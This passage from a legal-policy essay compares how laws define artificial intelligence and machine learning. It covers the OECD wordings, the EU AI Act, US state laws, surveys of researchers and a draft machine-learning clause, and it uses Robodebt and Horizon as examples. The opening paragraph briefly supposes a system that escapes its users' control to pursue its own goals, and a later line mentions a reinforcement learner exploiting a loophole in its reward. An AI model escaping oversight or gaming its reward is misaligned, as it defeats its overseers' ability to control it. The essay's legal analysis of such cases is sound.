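In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) raises a more serious objection to both versions. A system that escapes its users' control and pursues its own goals is no longer pursuing human-defined objectives, so on his reading the law would stop applying to it just when it became dangerous. He finds the same gap in the revised definition because he takes "implicit" to mean implied by the explicit objective.

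The objection is weak because both OECD wordings can cover a system that pursues goals other than the ones people set for it. The 2019 wording covers any system that "can" produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a system doesn't lose this ability by pursuing other goals. The 2023 wording doesn't specify who must set the objectives, so a court could count a goal that emerged during training as an implicit objective. Drafters can still avoid the argument, without losing anything, by leaving out who defines the objectives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this when it adapted the OECD definition for its AI Risk Management Framework and wrote only "a given set of objectives".

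### From percepts to inputs

The table below compares the textbook's agent with the four official definitions.

| Element | Russell and Norvig | Section 238(g) | OECD 2019 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | OECD 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept | Anything the sensors receive | "Perception", as one ability among several | Absent | Inputs used to "perceive" environments | "The input it receives" |
| Action | Anything the actuators do to the environment | "Physical action", "acting" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment | As in OECD 2019, plus "options for information or action" | Outputs, now including content, that can influence an environment |
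| Performance measure | A score for the states of the environment | "Goals", in paragraph (5) | "Human-defined objectives" | "Human-defined objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Rationality | Choosing the best expected outcome | "Designed to act rationally", in paragraph (5) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Learning | Optional | One of several alternatives | Absent | Models abstracted "in an automated manner" | Adaptiveness, which varies |
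| Autonomy | Reliance on the agent's own percepts and learning | Absence of "significant human oversight" | "Varying levels" | Absent | Levels vary |

In the textbook, an agent's actions affect the same environment that its percepts come from. The robot vacuum cleaner, for example, sucks up dirt and then senses a clean floor. The OECD definition replaces percepts with inputs and actions with outputs, and it does not require this feedback. The inputs can come from one place and the outputs can go to another. A program that reads a loan application and prints a score qualifies even if it never receives information about what happened to the applicant. This suits regulation well because many of the systems that worry legislators only give advice.

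The change also leaves the definition with a very weak test of action. Weitzel finds it hard to imagine a working machine whose outputs cannot "influence" some physical or virtual environment, since even a change in a computer's memory moves electrons. He points out that the phrase about influence might grammatically apply only to "decisions". But the OECD's unofficial Spanish translation applies it to all four types of output.

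An objective is also a weaker requirement than a performance measure. The OECD definitions require only that a system have objectives, not that it achieve them or choose sensibly between ways of doing so. They therefore leave out rationality, which is central to the textbook's account.

Dropping the rationality requirement mostly helps regulators. If a definition required rational action, a manufacturer could argue that its product made decisions too poor to count as AI, much as the unreliable self-driving car in Schuett's example falls outside a definition that requires systems to achieve goals. The OECD wording covers systems whether or not they perform well. But nothing replaced rationality as a way to separate AI from simpler software, so that distinction has to rest on the definition's other elements.

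Some policy documents still included rationality in their definitions. Norway's 2020 national strategy borrows from a European Commission expert group and describes systems that perceive their environment and decide "the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal". This is close to the textbook's definition, and it does no harm in a strategy that imposes no duties.

### Two senses of autonomy

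Autonomy in Russell and Norvig concerns the source of an agent's knowledge, but in the legal texts it concerns what people do while the machine is running. Section 238(g), for example, refers to human oversight.

The British government separated these ideas in a 2023 white paper, which Weitzel reprints in part. "Adaptivity" means that developers train some systems, once or continually, and that these systems find patterns people cannot easily discern. "Autonomy" means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control. The government wanted both terms because the two properties cause different legal problems. Adaptivity makes it hard to explain an outcome, and autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility for one. Russell and Norvig's "autonomy" is closer to the white paper's "adaptivity".

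The OECD moved in the same direction in 2023 by listing adaptiveness beside autonomy. However, its phrase "after deployment" covers only learning that continues once people are using the product. A language model whose developers freeze its parameters before release has learned a great deal from its training text but has little adaptiveness in the OECD's sense. Weitzel criticises most legal definitions for not making clear which kind of learning they mean.

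He also argues that the legal sense of autonomy excludes almost nothing. When a user asks a laptop to show a photograph on a full 1,920 × 1,080 screen, the computer sets just over two million pixels, and the user chooses none of them. This example stretches the meaning of autonomy, since the program mostly follows values stored in the image file. But the OECD says only that levels of autonomy vary and sets no minimum, so its wording gives a court no clear reason to reject the argument.

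Bills differ on whether a system must have any minimum level of autonomy. Canada's Bill C-27 required a system to work at least "partly autonomously". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that "may" operate with varying levels of autonomy, so a model with none could still qualify. Weitzel suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy or, preferably, naming the decision over which the system has autonomy. For example, an employment law could refer to autonomy over dismissing a worker.

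### Where the OECD wording applies

The revised wording now appears in several binding laws. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act follows it closely, with some changes by the EU. The Act's definition contains both "infers" and "explicit or implicit objectives", which the OECD introduced in 2023, although Adams and colleagues list the Act among the users of the 2019 version. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted in May 2024, uses the revised OECD definition almost unchanged.

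Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, define an AI system in the same words, as any machine-based system that, for "any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. Both states left out autonomy and adaptiveness, so lawyers there have fewer grounds for arguing that simple software falls outside the definition.

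California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies similar wording to an "artificial intelligence model". This blurs the distinction between a model and the system built around it, though the law's main duties depend on narrower terms and a training-compute threshold. An Assembly version of the bill that became New York's RAISE Act used older wording, combining "human-defined objectives" with the US Code's sentence on inputs.

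Policymakers in Chile and Peru also followed the 2019 version. Peru's 2023 law to promote AI changed "machine-based" to "electronic-mechanical", and Weitzel notes that this might exclude a purely electronic system with no moving parts. If so, the law would not cover chatbots.

### Researchers' definitions and policy definitions

Krafft and colleagues used the textbook's four approaches to find out whether researchers and policymakers mean the same thing by AI. In 2019 they surveyed 98 AI researchers, recruited mainly through mailing lists and universities. The researchers rated whether six technologies were based on AI. At least 74% agreed for the virtual assistant Siri, licence-plate readers and software that compares police booking photos. Only 11% agreed for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars. Sixty per cent agreed that the Roomba, a real version of the textbook's vacuum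 cleaner, was based on AI.

Eighteen of these researchers also wrote their own definitions, and 13 of them described an ideal standard of thought or behaviour instead of a human one. In a second survey, the team asked 86 researchers to choose from four definitions, and 65% chose one based on an ideal standard. The team repeated both surveys with people reached through social media and professional contacts.

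Krafft and colleagues also analysed 40 English-language policy documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title, taken from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch. Fifteen contained no definition. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. They worry that such definitions draw attention to imagined future machines and away from technology already in use. Their earlier research had found that government employees did not regard licence-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI, although most researchers in the survey did.

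The surveys give decent evidence that many researchers prefer the rational approaches, but the 18 written definitions are too few to add much, and the two coders who classified them agreed on only 56% at first. The policy documents came from governments, companies and campaign groups, and most were guidelines, so they are better evidence of what legislators were likely to read than of what legislators enacted.

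As one check, Krafft and colleagues also counted how many definitions contained the word "human", and found it in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions. This is a flawed way to identify definitions that compare AI with people. It would include the OECD's 2019 definition because that contains "human-defined", yet Krafft and colleagues recommend that definition as one that fits researchers' views.

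The four approaches also cannot show whether policymakers favour definitions based on agents or on machine learning, because Krafft and colleagues count both kinds as ideal definitions. The sample definition for ideal thinking, from Google, describes AI as programming that "learns and adapts". The sample for ideal behaviour, from the European Commission, describes agents, meaning systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve goals.

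### Weitzel's hundred documents

Weitzel collected 100 laws, bills, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and sorted the wording of their definitions into common elements. Thirty-two documents did not define AI. Autonomy or decision-making appeared in 54, learning or adaptation in 46, outputs in 42, imitation of humans in 36, objectives in 33 and inference in 31. Only 17 named a particular technique, such as neural networks.

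Only 68 documents contain a definition, so these counts understate how common each element is among definitions. Autonomy or decision-making appears in about four-fifths of the definitions, and imitation of human beings in just over half, which is close to what Krafft and colleagues found in 2019. Weitzel also calculated how often the elements occur together and found only one negative correlation, between imitating humans and generating outputs. He connects this with the old dispute over whether to define AI by thought or by action.

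Weitzel claims that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI. The article's abstract uses a sundial as the example. A sundial is engineered, and one could say that it infers an output, the hour, from an input, the angle of the sun. Weitzel does not list the jurisdictions or show how he counted them, so readers cannot check the figure. The figure also depends on reading each word about as loosely as possible, whereas a court would normally read a definition as a whole and in light of the law's purpose.

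Weitzel adds that another third do not define AI at all, but he is counting documents, not jurisdictions. China alone accounts for several of the 32, and India has published some documents with a definition and some without. Weitzel meant to include only adopted policies, but his appendix contains proposals and the vetoed SB 1047. Many other entries are strategies or declarations, where a vague definition does little harm. He also did the coding alone, while Krafft and colleagues had three people classify each policy definition.

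He also makes a mistake about calculators. He writes that a pocket calculator would probably count as AI under the EU AI Act if a recital did not exclude systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", but his own appendix quotes those words from a British bill on automated decisions by public authorities. The study is therefore more reliable as a guide to which words drafters have used than as a measure of how many definitions fail.

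In the introduction to his article, Weitzel promises a definition of his own, but he does not give one. He concludes that a universal definition is probably impossible and advises legislators to choose whether to risk covering too much or too little. He would accept a definition that is too broad for autonomous weapons, because missing a dangerous system could be disastrous, and one that is too narrow for telemarketing, because a few extra calls do less harm than imposing compliance costs on every developer of a mobile app.

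Weitzel is more definite about laws aimed at the most powerful systems. In those laws, he would replace "inference" with machine learning, so the definition would depend on how a system learned instead of how it reasons. He accepts excluding programs that run entirely on hand-written logic because they have not shown the same capacity as learned models.

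## How to write a machine-learning definition, and the case for it

Like Weitzel, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, wants some AI laws to depend on machine learning. It advises policymakers not to define AI broadly if they intend to regulate only machine learning or deep learning. But a law that replaces "AI" with "machine learning" must still define machine learning. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, notes that some data scientists classify certain forms of regression as machine learning, while others regard them as standard statistics. A drafter therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on which methods people call machine learning.

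### Mitchell's definition

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the best-known definition in his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience E if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a spam filter, T is sorting e-mail, P might be the share of messages it sorts correctly, and E is the set of messages people have labelled.

Mitchell's definition works well in a textbook but badly in a statute. It requires improvement, so the maker of a filter that got worse during training could argue that the filter never learned anything. It also fits awkwardly with a language model whose developers froze its parameters before release, since the model no longer improves. The definition is also so broad that Mitchell accepts it covers an ordinary database, which answers queries better after users update its entries.

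### Training as a search for a rule

Statistical learning theory describes training without requiring that it succeed. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, uses this theory to interpret the EU AI Act. In the simplest case, people supply a set of examples, a family of candidate rules and a way of scoring mistakes. A training procedure then looks for the rule with the lowest average error on the examples:

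ĥ = arg min over h in H of (1/m) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input in example i, yᵢ is the outcome people recorded for it, and m is the number of examples. H is the family of candidate rules, which Poretschkin calls the hypothesis space. Each rule h in H makes a prediction, h(xᵢ), for example i. The loss function ℓ compares this prediction with the recorded outcome and gives a higher score to worse mistakes. Σ adds the scores for all m examples, and multiplying by 1/m gives the average. "Arg min" means the rule that makes this average smallest. That rule, ĥ, is the trained model.

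Suppose a bank has records of ten past loans. The borrowers' debt-to-income ratios were 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.61. The borrowers at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.61 defaulted, and the other seven repaid. The bank considers only rules of the form "refuse a loan if the ratio is above c", and it counts each mistake as 1 and each correct prediction as 0. A program then tries different values of c.

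| Refuse above | Borrowers it would wrongly refuse | Defaulters it would approve | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33, 0.38, 0.55 | None | 0.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.38, 0.55 | None | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | None | 0.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 0.58 | None | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.2 |

The program picks 0.40, which makes one mistake. Any cutoff from 0.38 up to just under 0.42 does equally well, so the programmer also needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the midpoint.

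People still make important choices about how to weigh mistakes and which rules to allow. If the bank decides that turning away a good customer is three times as bad as approving a defaulter, the cutoff of 0.40 scores 3 and 0.58 scores 2, so the program picks 0.58 from the same ten loans. The bank could also allow more complicated rules. "Refuse between 0.40 and 0.50, and above 0.58" makes no mistakes on the ten loans, but it refuses an applicant at 0.45 and approves one at 0.55, a pattern that is probably an accident of the small sample. Training is meant to find a rule that works for new applicants, and a low error on old loans is only evidence that it has.

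The formula also helps distinguish training from other kinds of optimisation. The route planner from Russell and Norvig's theory minimises expected travel time to choose a road for one trip, whereas training chooses a rule that the system will apply to many later cases.

Not all machine learning fits this formula exactly. In unsupervised learning there are no recorded outcomes, and the program looks for structure in the inputs, such as groups of similar customers. In reinforcement learning the program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers of large neural networks usually accept a low error rather than the lowest possible one. Schuett offers a model definition of supervised learning, which requires labelled pairs of inputs and outputs, and separate definitions for the other two kinds. Separate definitions help if a law targets a risk specific to one kind,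 such as a reinforcement learner exploiting a loophole in its reward, but a law about machine learning in general needs a definition based on the feature all three share.

### A draft clause

In all three kinds, data help to determine how the system turns inputs into outputs. Poretschkin reads the AI Act's capability to infer in a similar way, as requiring an input-output rule "at least partially shaped by data". A self-contained clause could read:

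> "Machine-learning system" means a machine-based system that uses a rule to turn inputs into outputs, where an automated procedure derived at least part of that rule from data. "Data" includes feedback on the system's own actions.

The past tense matters because it covers systems that stopped learning before anyone used them. By contrast, AFME (2024), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, told the European Commission that a system should count as adaptive only if it does adapt after deployment, not just if it could. It also said that most of its members' models cannot change without human sign-off. A definition that required learning after deployment would therefore miss most of those models, however much they had learned beforehand.

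The words "automated procedure" exclude rules that people work out for themselves. A loan officer who studies the same ten loans and settles on 0.40 has also derived a rule from data, but by judgement. Without these words, the clause would cover almost every rule based on experience.

The words "at least part" prevent a developer from escaping the clause by adding a few hand-written conditions. If the bank's software refuses everyone under 18 and then applies the learned cutoff, the clause still covers it. In explanatory notes that Sun and colleagues reprint, the drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention similarly distinguish AI from simpler software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". That distinction would not exclude a system with some rules from people and some from data. The convention's definition is still broader than machine learning, since the drafters call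 it a broad understanding of AI.

The clause also concerns a rule's origin rather than its form in the finished program. If a programmer copies the learned number into an ordinary line of code, an automated procedure still derived it from data. This matters because some respondents to a Commission consultation feared that developers would present AI systems as traditional software to escape regulation, according to the Centre for European Policy Studies' *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025).

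### How much of the rule must come from data

A drafter who wants a narrower law can require data to play a larger part. Poretschkin distinguishes five levels, each adding another way for data to shape the rule. The loan examples in the last column show how a bank might reach each level.

| Level | What the data determine | Poretschkin's examples | A loan system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules | A manager writes "refuse above 0.40" |
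| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression | A program sets the cutoff |
| 2 | A choice among options that people listed | Automatic selection of variables | A program decides whether to use debt, income or both |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods | A program builds its own series of questions about applicants |
| 4 | The features that the rule uses | Deep neural networks, large language models | A network finds its own patterns in raw bank statements |

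The ten-loan program is at Level 1 if one regards the cutoff as a free number in a fixed formula. Poretschkin adds that choosing one or two split points from a list fixed in advance may count as Level 2, but not Level 3. The draft clause covers Level 1 and above.

Many companies want a narrower definition. AFME argued that linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees are not AI because people design them and can easily understand them. CEPS reports that many other respondents agreed, and recommends that the definition cover only models with significant complexity and learning capabilities. The consultation drew roughly 380 responses, 47.2% of them from industry organisations, AI providers and companies using AI, and 5.74% from ordinary citizens. The results therefore reflect the preferences of regulated companies more than those of the public.

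A complexity threshold is also hard to apply. *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gives the example of a credit-scoring system that combines many logistic regressions, or even several such combinations. ACM could not tell how much a developer may combine before the result stops being a "statistical method". Poretschkin's levels don't solve this, because a fixed average of a thousand regressions arguably stays at Level 1 even though few people could follow it. A definition that starts at Level 1 avoids this problem but covers some very simple statistics.

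### Whether the origin of a rule should matter

Suppose a manager at another bank has never seen the ten loans but writes "refuse above 0.40" from long experience. The two banks' programs behave identically, so in Russell and Norvig's terms they have the same agent function. The draft clause covers only the first bank's program.

An applicant with a ratio of 0.45 would find this hard to accept, because both banks refuse the loan, and a cutoff that is unfair at one is unfair at the other. Poretschkin gives a more realistic example from 2026, in which a largely hand-designed credit scorecard predicted defaults almost as well as a more automated one. Coglianese argues more generally that learning algorithms are "just mathematical constructs" until someone uses them in a way that affects people. US road-safety officials regulate car parts because of what they do in a vehicle, and Coglianese thinks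 algorithms should be treated in much the same way.

But the origin of a rule does affect how a regulator can investigate it. An inspector at the first bank can ask who recorded the defaults, whether ten loans are enough, and why each mistake counted equally. The second bank has no training set, so the inspector has to ask the manager for reasons. Some duties therefore make sense only for learned systems. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, sets quality requirements for the data used to train models in high-risk systems. A law can define its overall scope broadly and still limit duties of this kind to machine learning.

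To tell the two identical programs apart, an inspector needs records of how the developers made each one. Unless the law requires companies to keep these records, the first bank could claim that a manager chose the number.

### The campaign for a "Machine Learning Act"

The Center for Data Innovation made one of the most explicit cases for a machine-learning definition while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Its analyst Patrick Grady argued that the Commission's proposal covered most software, although policymakers who criticise AI are usually thinking of machine learning. Grady (2023) gives the reason in *EU Finally Moving Forward with Machine Learning Act*: "AI concerns about transparency, autonomy, and responsibility are only pertinent to ML." He also warned that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for a high-risk system.

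The word "only" is too strong. It can be hard to find out how a hand-written benefits rule works or who is responsible for it, and the New York bill began with complaints of this sort. Grady's case is more convincing as a claim that machine learning makes these problems worse. Coglianese takes this position on transparency, saying that the results of machine learning are harder to interpret than those of other statistical tools.

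The Center's proposed definition appears in *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), a press release from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. It covers systems that use machine learning "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". The wording was meant to limit the law to machine learning that people cannot interpret, but people can know a model's parameters without understanding them. Anyone can look up the parameters of a language model that is free to download, so the definition arguably excludes it. Yet if a software company sold the ten-loan program to a bank and kept the cutoff secret, the definition could cover that program, even though its rule contains only one number.

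ITIF presents this narrow definition as technology-neutral because it would cover only technology with risks that other systems do not pose. By contrast, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) use neutrality to argue that AI law should not favour one technical design over another unless a higher-order goal such as accountability clearly justifies it. Their paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, was written for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. A machine-learning clause favours hand-written rules because it exempts them. Whether that is justified depends on whether learned systems are harder to hold to account.

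A better argument for a machine-learning definition is that it is simpler to draft. The AI Act covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as well as machine learning, and the law firm Linklaters objects, in its note on the Commission's guidelines, that "All computer programs use logic." If so, a definition that includes logic-based AI needs a further test to exclude ordinary software. A machine-learning definition doesn't need that test, because it can leave out logic-based AI and cover only systems that learn from data.

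Determinism is a less reliable test. FEDMA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), from a European marketing association, contrasts learning-based, "non-deterministic" AI with traditional systems that follow fixed rules. But the learned cutoff of 0.40 always gives the same answer for the same input. A chatbot's answers may vary because its developers programmed it to choose at random among likely words, and a hand-written program can use random numbers too.

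### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The case for a machine-learning definition rests mainly on the premise that nobody wrote down what the system does. This is truer of some systems than others. In the ten-loan example, people wrote the form of the rule and a program filled in one number, which anyone can read. At Level 4, data also determine which features of the input matter, and a developer who looks at the parameters usually won't find the rule stated in a form a person could follow.

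AFME argues, fairly, that regression and simple decision trees do not raise the same concerns about explanation as more advanced systems. This supports lighter transparency duties for them, but not necessarily an exemption from checks on their data, because a model that is easy to understand can still be based on bad records.

### Bias in the data

Suppose the bank's staff recorded the borrowers at 0.42 and 0.47 as defaulters after one late payment, but gave the borrower at 0.55 more time. If the staff had given all three more time, the only default on record would be the one at 0.61, and the program would have chosen a cutoff of 0.58, with no errors. The staff's unequal treatment lowers the cutoff to 0.40. The bank then refuses later applicants with ratios between 0.40 and 0.58, although nobody at the bank decided to treat them harshly.

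In one well-known case, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women, according to a 2018 Reuters report cited by Coglianese. CEPS found in 2025 that consultation respondents were particularly worried about discrimination by AI in policing, employment and financial services. Their answers are evidence of concern, but they cannot show how much bias exists or whether learned systems discriminate more than the people or rules they replace.

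Grady accepts that machine learning can make bias worse but says studies show that it is easier to remove bias from such systems than from their human operators. The loan program shows why this might be true. Once someone corrects the two records, the bank can retrain the program and get a new cutoff in seconds, whereas a prejudiced loan officer may not change at all. But the bank first has to notice that the records are wrong. A law requiring companies to check their training data gives them a reason to look, and this is probably the best argument for treating learned systems separately.

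### Unfamiliar inputs

A trained model may also fail on cases that its data did not include. None of the ten borrowers had a ratio above 0.61. A retired applicant with large savings, a small pension and a ratio of 1.5 might be a safe customer, but both the learned rule and the manager's rule refuse the loan. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle shows that built-in behaviour can also fail when circumstances change.

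Written rules can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs too, but people can predict those failures more easily than they can with machine learning. Someone who reads "refuse above 0.40" can see that the rule ignores savings. Developers of a neural network that recognises pedestrians have to test it to find its failures, and they may not think of the right tests. Some systems also keep learning after release, so their performance can change as they process new data. Coglianese cites a warning from a legal study of medical devices that people will not always be able to predict how such software will react.

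### Abilities that nobody specified

A large language model learns mainly by predicting text. Its developers do not list every task it should be able to do, but it may acquire skills such as translating or writing code during training because they can help it predict text. Some of these abilities are unwelcome. The makers of the model behind AlienChat, for example, probably did not intend it to produce obscene material.

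This premise is true of far fewer than all learned systems. The loan program can only approve or refuse, and more data won't enable it to translate. Meyers and colleagues describe how the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models during the AI Act's negotiations led lawmakers to add separate rules for general-purpose models. If unspecified abilities are the main worry, those models are a better target than machine learning as a whole.

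### Whether developers know

Schuett considers definitions based on technical approaches practicable and precise, because developers know how they built their systems. The disputes over regression are mostly about labels, so they do little to undermine this claim. AFME insists that regression is not AI, but it describes what happens "once the model is specified and trained", so its members could answer the question in the draft clause even if they objected to the result.

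Companies that buy software may find the question harder. Coglianese points out that what people call "an" algorithm is often several algorithms built into one system, which developers update over time. A bank might know that it never trained anything but not know whether a supplier did. The law could require suppliers to tell their customers. Old systems are harder to classify, because a number in the code may have come from a statistical study or from a manager who left years ago.

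Schuett nevertheless considers definitions based on techniques both over-inclusive, because a program that learns to play a game needs no regulation, and under-inclusive, because no single technique accounts for every risk. Schuett proposes combining a technique with a use, for example in a law on police use of facial recognition "based on supervised learning". The draft clause can be combined with a use in the same way. Because it does not depend on a particular training method, it may last longer than a list of techniques.

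### The systems behind recent laws

Most of the products that lawmakers have discussed in recent years use machine learning. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in response to systems such as ChatGPT. When the Commission asked for examples of manipulative AI, respondents named deepfakes, conversational bots and social media recommendation algorithms, according to CEPS. ACM's examples were bots based on large language models and fake recordings of real people. Nearly all of these products depend on training, although a simple recommendation system can run on hand-written rules.

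These examples come from people the Commission asked about AI, so they were likely to think of the latest technology. If the Commission had asked about harmful automated decisions instead, the list might have been different and included rule-based systems.

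## What a machine-learning definition misses and what it catches by mistake

Two of the most damaging computer systems that public bodies have used in recent decades did not learn from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients based on simple division. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches using evidence from faulty accounting software. A law limited to machine learning would not have covered either system.

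### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry written by APRA, the country's banking and insurance regulator. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the department took their income from tax office data, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported.

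This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

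or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The worker actually owes nothing.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and later settled with victims for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

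Robodebt applied its averaging rule to a great deal of data, but officials chose that rule, and no automated procedure derived any part of it from examples. Robodebt therefore falls outside a definition based on where a rule came from. A broader definition of AI might not have covered it either, since a court could easily decide that dividing a number by 26 is the kind of basic data processing that the European Commission excludes.

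### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. In one case, the screen froze while a branch was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of the enter key recorded the same money again. The Post Office made branch managers repay the supposed shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

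In December 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had caused such shortfalls. It described the first version of Horizon as "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, put the number of people convicted based on Horizon data at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves.

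Horizon is harder to cover than Robodebt because it only kept accounts, and people at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. Even a law on automated decisions might not have covered it.

### Whether other laws are enough

One defence of a machine-learning definition is that other laws already govern ordinary software. *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, from the Finnish computing research institute HIIT, supports the narrower definition that the EU's member governments proposed for the Act. It makes the related argument that a focused definition would clearly leave member states free to pass their own laws on other computer systems.

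Ordinary law sometimes works well. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, an explainer from the think tank CEPS, note that racial and gender bias in computer programs goes back to the 1970s. In a well-known case from that period, a doctor at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, and adjusted it until its choices matched those of human selectors. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had broken discrimination law, which applied whether people or a program made the choices.

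Robodebt also broke existing law, and the government eventually had to give up the debts. The summary from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. By then the scheme had run for more than four years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep averaging everyone else's income.

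Ordinary law made matters worse in the Horizon cases because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Branch managers could rarely produce that evidence because they had no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, cites a book on the Post Office scandal as an example of automated injustice that victims found extremely hard to challenge.

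The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to explicitly define software as a product. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who receives a false bill from a welfare agency would usually have to rely on another law.

The main weakness of existing law in these cases is that it worked too late. A duty to test the system on real cases before using it would probably have exposed the flaw in income averaging, because many people on benefits have irregular work. A legislature can impose such a duty without calling the system AI. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. An outside body matters because officials might have ignored a testing duty. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard they had ignored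 advice about whether the scheme was legal.

### Bryson's argument

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, objects to narrow definitions because companies can avoid them. When she made this argument in a March 2022 *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, some negotiators wanted the AI Act to cover only "complex" machine learning and other reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent. The Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* quotes her view that this restriction could leave systems without oversight.

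Phrases like these give a company two ways to avoid regulation. It can go to court and argue that its product is not complex, or that people do not ordinarily think of it as intelligent. It can also redesign the product. It could translate a machine-learning model into step-by-step code, which Renda and Engler say is easier than one might think, or switch to a simpler method that the law does not cover, even if it works less well.

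The draft clause in the previous section still covers a learned rule that developers have copied into ordinary code. But if a company replaces the model with new rules written by its staff, it no longer has a machine-learning system. The public may be worse off, because the new rules may make more mistakes and are not subject to the same checks.

Bryson's solution is to attach duties to the effect of a decision. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, argue that any system that might "decide" something life-changing should meet the same standard of care, whether it uses Excel macros, a large language model or "steam-punk clockwork". This standard would clearly have covered Robodebt. They also argue that if a system might decide without a person present, people should check beforehand how it makes decisions and be able to review the decision afterwards.

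In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2025), Bryson recalls a 90-minute phone call with a German official who insisted that machine learning differs from ordinary computing. She agreed but thought the difference irrelevant. She writes that someone who is refused a loan should get enough explanation to check that the lender respected their rights, whatever technology the lender uses, even "clockwork and hamsters". A company with a simple system should find it easy to show that it took proper care.

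Her argument depends on the duties being light, because including a simple system does little harm if it costs little to document. In the same chapter, she recalls that her co-author Meeri Haataja estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the AI Act at roughly €80,000 to €200,000, depending on the company, while an American think tank had claimed a figure closer to €2 million a year. Even the lower figure would be a lot of money for a small firm whose only system is an Excel macro. Haataja and Bryson opposed several duties that the European Parliament wanted to add, partly because heavier burdens would encourage companies to pretend that their systems were not intelligent.

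Companies could find ways around Bryson's test too. New York's first task force could not agree on what counted as a "decision", and "life-changing" is no clearer. A company could also have an employee approve every recommendation on a screen, then argue that a person was present. The courts would need to decide whether the employee really considered each case. Bryson is right that the technique is a poor guide to the harm, but companies could still dispute whether a law based on consequential decisions applied to them.

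### Regression and other old statistics

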